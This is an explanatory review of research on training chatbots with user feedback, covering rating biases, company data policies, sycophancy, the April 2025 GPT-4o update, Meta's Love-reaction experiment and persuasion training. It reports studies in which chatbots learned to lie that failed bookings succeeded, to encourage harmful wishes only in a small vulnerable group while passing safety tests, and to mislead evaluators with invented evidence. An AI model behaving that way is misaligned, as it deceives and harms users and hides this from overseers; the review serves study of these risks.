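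Drugs or existing illness can make the cause of a psychotic episode even harder to identify. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. His doctors attributed the episode to substance use, but the chatbot could still have made it worse or delayed treatment. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) provisionally proposes that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

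Chatbots' replies are easier to test than their effects on users. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test that gives chatbots 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, then checks how the chatbots reply. Contemporary models still showed behaviours associated with those spirals, so the problem isn't confined to the older models the users had talked to. The test can't show how a different reply would have affected the person reading it.

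Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, note that most evidence on AI psychosis consists of case reports, opinion pieces and simulations. They used a medical centre's health records, which can reveal cases that never reach a journalist or support group. But records alone can't separate a chatbot's effect from an illness that was already developing. An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, but a company could randomly give some users a less sycophantic version of its chatbot and then compare their mental health with that of other users.

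## What signals chatbots collect from their users

A company that runs a chatbot can see which buttons people press, what they type and when they come back. It usually can't see what they believed before the conversation or what they did afterwards. Most of its data is therefore about approval and engagement, and it has to guess whether people's beliefs or actions changed.

### What a rating leaves out

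A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives on purpose. Suppose four people ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city. The table shows how likely each was to accept before and after the conversation, from 0 to 100. (The numbers are invented.)

| Person | Before | After | Rating | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 85 | Thumbs-up | Took the job, regrets it |
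| B | 30 | 70 | Thumbs-up | Took the job, is glad |
| C | 70 | 30 | Thumbs-up | Turned it down, regrets it |
| D | 50 | 50 | Thumbs-up | Turned it down, is glad |

The company records four identical ratings. From these it can't tell that the chatbot hardly affected A and D, that it moved B and C in opposite directions, or that two of the four regret their decision. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn only what the replies had in common, which might be a warm tone.

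Ratings also miss errors that users don't notice. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024) found that people were more satisfied with answers they believed to be correct, but whether an answer was actually correct had no significant effect on how correct they thought it was. Some people gave high ratings even when they noticed a problem. Of 25 comments about bias in an answer, 14 came with a high satisfaction rating.

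Other explicit signals also have limits. A heart emoji can express thanks for sympathy or for good advice. Star ratings show degrees of approval, but one person's three stars may mean the same as another's five. Asking someone to choose between two replies avoids that problem, though the preferred reply may still be bad. The website Chatbot Arena collects such choices, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that its visitors come to evaluate the models, so their questions include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than everyday use does.

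Approval is only loosely connected to engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared new users of Meta's chatbot by how they rated replies on their first day. Users whose thumbs-up ratio was 10 percentage points higher had 5% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If half of users would otherwise have stayed, that would raise the share to about 51%.

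### Who gives ratings

Users rarely rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on only about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot give a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems, with some kinds of request attracting ratings 10 to 30 times as often as others.

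Satisfied and dissatisfied users click feedback buttons more often than neutral ones, according to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), so the people who give ratings don't represent users as a whole. Asking everyone for feedback brings in some users who would otherwise stay silent but annoys others, so it replaces one bias with another.

Ratings can greatly understate satisfaction if users are more likely to rate replies they dislike. Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 satisfy the user and 1,000 don't. If users rate 0.5% of the replies that satisfy them and 5% of those that don't, the company gets 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. Only 47% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the replies satisfied the user.

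If the company knew how often each group gave ratings, it could correct the result by dividing each count by that group's rate:

$$\frac{45/0.005}{45/0.005 + 50/0.05} = \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 0.9$$

*USM* (2024) used a version of this method for surveys in a recommendation system, weighting answers by each user's estimated chance of responding. The method works if the chance of responding depends on things the company can see, such as the user's past activity. In the chatbot example, it depends on satisfaction, which the company doesn't know for users who didn't respond.

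### What behaviour shows

Implicit feedback avoids some of this bias because everyone who uses the product produces it. But the same action can have opposite meanings.

| Behaviour | One explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replying | The conversation is interesting | The answer was wrong or incomplete |
| Rephrasing a question | The chatbot misunderstood | The user thought of a better question |
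| Asking for a new answer | The first answer was poor | The user wants several to compare |
| Copying text | The user plans to use it | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Accepting a suggestion | The suggestion was good | The user didn't check it |
| Leaving | The problem is solved | The user gave up |
| Returning the next day | The chatbot was useful | The user has a habit or nowhere else to turn |

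Chai used conversation length to train its reward model. A long conversation on an entertainment app may well mean that someone is having fun, but with a coding assistant it may mean that the code still doesn't work. In the Google logs, conversations in which the developer sounded unhappy lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 when the developer sounded happy and 4 when the tone was neutral.

More detailed records of behaviour can help predict users' preferences. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers and used webcams to track where they looked as they read chatbot replies. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. A website can record mouse movements without the user noticing, but it needs permission to use a webcam.

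### Feedback inside the conversation

People often react to a reply in their next message, and a language model can search for these reactions. Using this method, Nam and colleagues found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. Most of it was negative. In a sample of messages, the automatic labels matched human labels 75% of the time.

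Liu and colleagues found far more feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. In longer conversations, feedback made up more than half of users' later messages. The two results are compatible because the researchers counted different things. A request like "Could you label the y-axis?" expresses no feeling, but Liu and colleagues counted it as feedback because it implies that the first chart fell short.

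Such feedback is harder to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to label every user message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models would probably do better. But praise can be misleading even when it is detected correctly, because users sometimes praised a chatbot for answering a request that it should have refused, or to encourage it to go further. A company that rewarded every praised reply could make its chatbot less safe.

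Training on these messages had mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint, then fine-tuned smaller models on the rewrites. Using the complaints raised one small model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on a test of longer and harder questions from 28.0 to 23.4. This may be because complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which does harm when the instructions are already clear.

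Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem lies in how researchers measure the benefit of feedback. They gave models 1,000 replies that had drawn complaints and asked for improved versions. The larger model fixed the fault in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed it in 26% and 53%. But for the larger model, when only the version written with the complaint fixed the fault, an AI judge preferred that version just 34% of the time. Liu and colleagues also relied on AI judges, so they may have underestimated the value of feedback.

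This doesn't settle whether training on feedback helps, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual replies and trained no model. They counted a new reply as a success if it addressed the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read the complaint. They also found that only 48% of the complaints contained a lesson for everyone who asks the same question. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction helps that person, but training on it could make the model give everyone else vegan recipes.

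Neither team looked for changes of opinion, but a company could search its logs for them in much the same way. A user who begins by calling a vaccine dangerous and ends by asking where to get it has revealed something close to a change of belief without filling in a questionnaire. But people may say they agree just to end an argument, and some would have changed their minds anyway. An A/B test could account for those who would have changed their minds anyway.

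### What users say about themselves

What users tell a chatbot often reveals more than their reactions to its replies. People describe their health, debts and relationships because they need advice that fits their situation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) also lists files, shared screens, location and, in its mobile apps, call and message logs among the data Google collects. People may also tell a chatbot about each other. According to Naidu's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025), Meta's privacy policy covers information that someone else gives its AI about a user.

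Stored memory carries such details into later conversations. When its memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its replies, and eligible users can view, edit and delete a summary of what it has stored. Such a record can easily be wrong or out of date, since someone who asks about a diabetes drug may be asking for a parent, and a person who was job-hunting in March may have found work by June. The record also describes the user without measuring whether the chatbot has changed them.

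### What companies keep and train on

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train its models. When a user rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

The table compares the main rules for personal accounts. They come from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *US privacy policy* (2026), Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's privacy notice.

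| Company | When it trains on chats | How long it keeps chats | What a rating does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By default, unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Allows training on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years in training data | Stores the whole conversation for up to 5 years and allows training on it |
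| Google | While "Keep activity" is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with "Keep activity" off | With "Keep activity" off, shares up to the last 24 hours of chats, which Google may keep for 3 years |

All three companies make exceptions, for example for safety or legal reasons. Each also offers temporary or incognito chats that it doesn't normally use for training. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but its rules for commercial products allow it to train on conversations that a customer's employees rate, unless the customer has disabled the rating buttons.

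A user who opts out or deletes a chat may be too late to remove it from training. OpenAI may keep material that it has already separated from the user's account, and Anthropic doesn't remove chats from training runs that have already started. Once human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

Meta also uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts, reels and ads they see on its social networks. This began in most regions on 16 December 2025, as Meta (2025) announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*. Someone who chats about hiking might see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta promises not to base ads on conversations about topics such as religion, politics or health, but the promise doesn't mention posts. Users can adjust their ad and feed preferences, but they can't opt out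 of this use of their chats, according to 9to5Mac's *AI interactions will soon start shaping the ads you see*. The announcement gives no retention period and doesn't cover model training, though Han and colleagues' work shows that Meta has trained models on users' reactions.

### Clicks and purchases

Advertising gives companies a reason to record what people do after a conversation. OpenAI began testing ads in the US on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below replies for adults on the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI chooses them based on the current conversation. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that OpenAI matches ads to queries its own system writes, and that advertisers can't see those queries.

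OpenAI may receive information from advertisers about what people buy, according to its privacy policy. Purchases can reveal more than clicks, which may show only curiosity. Advertisers can ask OpenAI to show their ads to people likely to take a further step, such as buying something, according to OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

*ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026) reports that companies that advertise on ChatGPT install OpenAI's code on their own websites. In tests on a phone, the code sent OpenAI information about the pages visited, along with an identifier tied to the user's ChatGPT account. OpenAI could therefore connect a conversation with a later purchase.

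Other companies may learn about conversations too. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA found six of nine chatbots passing this information to outside trackers. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would announce any change.

Purchases measure changes in behavior more directly than ratings do, but a person who buys boots after seeing an ad may have planned to buy them anyway. An A/B test could show how many purchases the ad caused, or how many a chatbot's own recommendations caused. OpenAI says its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers. If so, purchase data can improve the choice of ads without training ChatGPT to write answers that sell products. This separation depends on company policy, because OpenAI can hold both the conversation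 and the record of the sale.

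## What a chatbot learns when it is trained to win approval

Companies train chatbots on users' ratings to get better replies, but a reply can also win a thumbs-up by influencing the user. Researchers call this feedback gaming, and it ranges from mild flattery to lying about whether a task succeeded.

### The incentive argument

The argument that training on ratings leads to manipulation has four steps:

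1. Training makes a chatbot more likely to produce whatever earns a high score.
2. The score comes from people, directly or through a reward model.
3. People's ratings depend on their beliefs and feelings, which a reply can influence.
4. Influencing people is therefore one way to earn a high score, and training may find it.

If flattering replies earn slightly higher ratings than blunt ones, training makes flattery more common, even if nobody intends it to. Training would make correct arithmetic more common in the same way if that earned higher ratings.

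Training raises scores, sometimes even when users dislike the result, as happened with version 12 of Meta's AI characters. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the chatbot already produces now and then. If a chatbot never threatens its users, there are no threats to reward. The chatbot can still reach extreme behaviour gradually, if each round of training makes slightly more extreme replies common enough to be rewarded in the next.

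People provide only part of the score that current chatbots are trained on, and a manipulative reply may do badly on a company's other rewards, such as those for correct answers.

People can clearly be influenced, but the argument also requires them to give higher ratings to replies that influence them or tell them what they want to hear. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this for sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three collections of human choices between replies. Agreeing with a user isn't sycophantic if the user is right, so the researchers had an AI model judge both whether each user's claim deserved agreement and how far each reply agreed with it.

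The last column of the table covers only claims about morality or relationships that the AI model judged invalid. It gives the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Preferred reply was less agreeable | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
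| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

People usually preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly, and often when agreement was appropriate. The exception was visitors to Chatbot Arena, who strongly favoured replies that endorsed mistaken moral claims. They are the group most like a chatbot's ordinary users, since they judge answers to their own questions, so this result should concern a company that trains on its users' ratings more than one that pays annotators.

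Even a slight preference can produce a strong habit. Suppose half of a chatbot's candidate replies agree with a mistaken user and half correct them, and the reward model always scores agreement slightly higher. Best-of-four selection then sends a correction only when all four candidates are corrections:

$$1 - 0.5^4 \approx 0.94$$

About 94% of the replies that users see would agree with them. The size of the reward model's preference makes no difference, because selection depends only on which score is highest. In practice, replies also differ in ways unrelated to agreement, which weakens the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) looks for a similar path in reinforcement learning, from biased human choices to a biased reward model and then to a more agreeable chatbot. It proposes changing the training so that agreement with users' views can't increase.

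Whether a chatbot learns to manipulate users also depends on how easily it can win their approval honestly. If it can find the right answer, giving that answer will usually please the user. Manipulation is more useful for winning approval when the truth is unwelcome, or when the chatbot has failed and the user can't tell.

### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built situations of exactly these kinds. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and repeated the following steps until its ratings stopped rising:

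1. The chatbot talks with many simulated users.
2. The simulated users judge the conversations. The best get a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down.
3. Training makes the chatbot more likely to reply as it did in the thumbs-up conversations, and less likely to reply as it did in the others.
4. The updated chatbot talks with users again.

The training method needed only these binary ratings, not choices between two replies, so it suited the kind of feedback that companies get for free. A second language model simulated the users, and conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried four settings.

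| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | To say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking |
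| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant at first | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had behaved well in most of these situations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

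The booking results don't depend on users having any special weakness, since anyone who can't see the error can be fooled. The researchers call the smoking setting unrealistic, but it shows how training on approval could lead a chatbot to change what people do. Getting users to smoke earned the chatbot no direct reward, but users who had just enjoyed a cigarette gave it better ratings later in the conversation.

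### Singling out 2% of users

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers thought this was especially unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, since many real people would appreciate being told a difficult truth. They therefore split the simulated users into two groups. One group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, and had background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on it. The other group rewarded sound advice, and their descriptions suggested they were more independent.

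Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. This happened even when their descriptions did not call them gullible, as long as something in the text distinguished them from other users.

Some arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose that 980 ordinary users and 20 manipulable users each rate one conversation. Sound advice wins a thumbs-up from 80% of the ordinary users and 30% of the manipulable ones, while encouragement wins one from 20% and 90%. (The numbers are invented.)

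| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from manipulable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 196 | 18 | 214 |
| Encourages only manipulable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only the manipulable users earns the highest total. A company looking at overall approval would see it rise slightly, from 79.0% to 80.2%.

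The company would not have caught this with standard tests either. Training on ratings often had no effect on the chatbot's scores in public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users could be manipulated, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original model's, because it had learned to treat those users differently and the test questions did not come from users like them.

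### Safeguards and the objection to simulation

In one of two attempts to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This barely reduced the harmful replies in the therapy-style chats, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.

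The other safeguard was a separate model that read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to divert users instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy-style and political chats, the filter caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that passed still taught the chatbot harmful behaviour.

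One objection is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so it is no surprise that the chatbot learned to give them. The researchers reply that the simulation needs to be realistic only for a small minority of people, since 2% of users were enough to teach the chatbot this behaviour. They add that repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real users' reactions would be very expensive and might be unethical in these settings. They also found similar behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

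The reply makes it plausible that real ratings could teach a chatbot to target vulnerable people, but it doesn't show how likely this is. Real ratings are rare: if 2% of users were manipulable and reacted to 0.1% of messages, their reactions would cover only 2 in every 100,000 messages, and it is unclear whether training would pick up such a rare pattern. A company's other rewards would also count against encouraging drug use. But real users disclose far more about themselves than a short background description does, which gives a chatbot more information to use.

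### Real people judging wrong answers

Williams and colleagues also pointed to an experiment with real evaluators in Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people each had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story, and ten students each had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning.

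The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One predicted people's choices on Chatbot Arena, and the other predicted evaluations of answers to this kind of question. In the programming task, a program earned a reward by passing two easy tests, which roughly matched how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before training | After training |
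|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, evaluations of answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers became barely more correct, if at all. On the story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test that a student wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people much less often, which suggests that the choice of reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

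A later review of the code weakened this evidence considerably. In December 2025, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reported that the training procedure had cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the story at all. Training could therefore reward a model for sounding right, but hardly for being right more often. Carroll had also co-led the simulation with thumbs-up ratings, so the criticism did not come from someone who doubted the general risk.

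Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions, the one that used Chatbot Arena choices, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards while getting worse at the task. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but rewards still did not rise as accuracy fell. The newer model or another change to the set-up may therefore explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problems had also lost part of their text.

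Wen's team told the critics that they had deliberately left the information out, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That reasonably describes some evaluators, though a company would normally try to give its reward model the material it needs. The original experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers after a model has trained under these conditions, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training on annotators' judgements creates them.

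### Sycophancy that begins before the ratings

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on training with human preferences. A few developers publish copies of their models from every stage of training, which makes it possible to check this claim. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for three kinds of sycophancy.

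Much of the sycophancy was present before the preference stage of training. Before any post-training, the models sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time on opinion questions, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree or disagree. After supervised fine-tuning, every sycophancy score had already reached at least 92% of its level after the preference stage. That stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases came from a later stage, which rewarded answers that software could check and involved no human approval.

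These results don't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. The models learned partly by imitating text from larger chatbots that had already been through preference training, so they may have picked up human preferences indirectly. The preference stage used prepared pairs of replies, so it didn't test what happens when a company adds live ratings from its users.

Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every model deferred to claims in a question even before post-training, and that a claim from a professor had more influence than one from an unreliable source. But when a user merely objected to a correct answer, models without post-training mostly kept it, and every model became more likely to abandon it after post-training. Yang and colleagues found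 that even models without post-training often gave up correct answers, probably because the simulated users in their study gave reasons and citations as well as objecting.

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a description of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Chatbots that store information about their users may therefore agree with them more.

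### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 is the clearest public case of ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used chatbot. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes together, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

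Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Such tests compare thumbs ratings, choices between replies and how much people use the product. The results suggested that people liked the new version, as one would expect if the model had become better at winning approval through flattery. The test measured nearly the same thing that the new reward encouraged, so it could confirm that approval had risen but not that the answers had improved.

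Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions, and it relied on the numbers.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

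OpenAI then announced several changes:

- It would test for sycophancy before releases, and treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.
- It would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback.
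- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.
- It would give users more control over the chatbot's personality.

Most of these changes add information that doesn't depend on a user's immediate approval. More personalisation could counteract these changes, since people may choose a personality that flatters them.

### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta tested the effect of a single reward, whereas OpenAI changed several things at once. In that experiment, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to this prediction.

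The researchers had chosen Love reactions partly because they were linked to people coming back. New users whose share of Love reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, a slightly stronger link than for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to send Love reactions and to return.

The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests.

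All three versions weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

| Version | Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | | | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Love reactions are rare, so the 28% increase raised the rate only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained for Love reactions. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models, not the users in the A/B test.

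The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be part of what people want. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a real improvement for those users.

The farewells are harder to defend. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training therefore made the chatbot say goodbye more often. The aggressive version sometimes did so for no reason, and in one conversation it said goodbye repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained for Love reactions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

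The chatbot's habit of saying goodbye too often shows that training on approval reinforces whatever goes along with a good rating, whether or not it helps anyone. The habit isn't manipulation in any serious sense, since it neither deceives users nor exploits a weakness. Approval also differs from engagement, since a reward for keeping people talking would have discouraged the farewells that earned hearts.

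Han and colleagues consider the moderate version a healthy balance. They suggest that future training could reward a predicted heart only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness. A chatbot could then say goodbye at the natural end of a conversation, but it would not be rewarded for repeating the goodbye.

### Ratings before and after regret

Needless farewells are easy to notice. A more serious problem would be a chatbot that weakened people's judgement and got good ratings for it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They considered three kinds of harm:

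- **Distorted beliefs:** the user comes to believe something false, for example because the chatbot confirms that strangers are following them.
- **Distorted value judgements:** the user adopts a moral verdict that doesn't reflect their own values, for example when the chatbot declares their partner toxic.
- **Distorted actions:** the user does something that doesn't fit their values, such as sending a family member a message that the chatbot wrote.

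The researchers distinguished conversations that could lead to such harm from the much rarer ones that showed signs it had happened. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and this was the most common severe problem.

They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations where the harm seemed to have happened, those with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs also got more thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of distorted value judgements or actions got far fewer.

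This is probably because people can only rate what they have noticed. Someone who has come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy feels that the chatbot helped them discover the truth, but someone who sends a message and sees its effect on a relationship may realise the mistake before giving a rating. Some users who had sent the chatbot's messages wrote that they regretted it instantly, or that the words were not their own.

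Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the harm. They often recognised distorted value judgements and actions by the user's regret, and people who express regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. Looking for regret would miss users who never realised that they had acted against their values, so the study doesn't show that people usually catch this kind of harm. It also can't show that the harmful parts of a conversation earned the good ratings, because people rated whole conversations and the researchers didn't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

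A company can reduce the problem by training on more than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial conversations, in which users invited the chatbot to take over their judgement, to test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the replies that this model scored highest did not much change how common harmful ones were. The model neither reproduced the apparent preference in users' ratings nor corrected for it.

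Asking people to rate a conversation again after a few weeks would detect more of the regret, and would fit OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It would work less well for people who had adopted a false belief and still held it, since they might rate the conversation as highly as they did on the first day.

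## How much feedback data persuasion needs

Training on thumbs-up ratings can teach a chatbot to influence people even when nobody wants it to. A campaign or retailer that wanted an influential chatbot could start with no feedback data, because current models already persuade people when instructed to. Improving on that has taken tens of thousands of conversations with measurements of how people's opinions changed, and the best models gained little from that data.

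### Persuasion with no feedback data

The AI persuaders in most experiments had no special training. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave commercial models only an instruction to provide information, and the models beat the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

Developers have already trained commercial models on human ratings, which might have made them persuasive. For a cleaner test in the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 open-ended conversations, without ratings or measurements of opinion. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, shifted people's opinions by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted them by 5.2 points and the 405-billion-parameter version by 8.7, slightly more than GPT-4o in the same experiment.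 Much of a model's ability to persuade therefore seems to come from its initial training text, which contains a great deal of human argument.

A model prompted to persuade doesn't always succeed. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts about ten political issues. GPT-4 was told to persuade and given a profile of each reader, but on average its texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did. In a second analysis in the same paper, GPT-4's texts were more persuasive than the neutral ones at low, middle and high starting opinions, which is hard to reconcile with equal averages. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the readers couldn't reply to it.

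### Training on changes of opinion

For the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of using data on changes of opinion.

One method was to train models to imitate persuasive conversations. The researchers first dropped conversations with models that were less persuasive than a written message from GPT-4o. For each remaining conversation, they predicted the person's final opinion from their starting opinion, the issue, their age, their politics and other details. They kept the quarter of conversations in which people's final opinions were furthest above the prediction, and fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of them.

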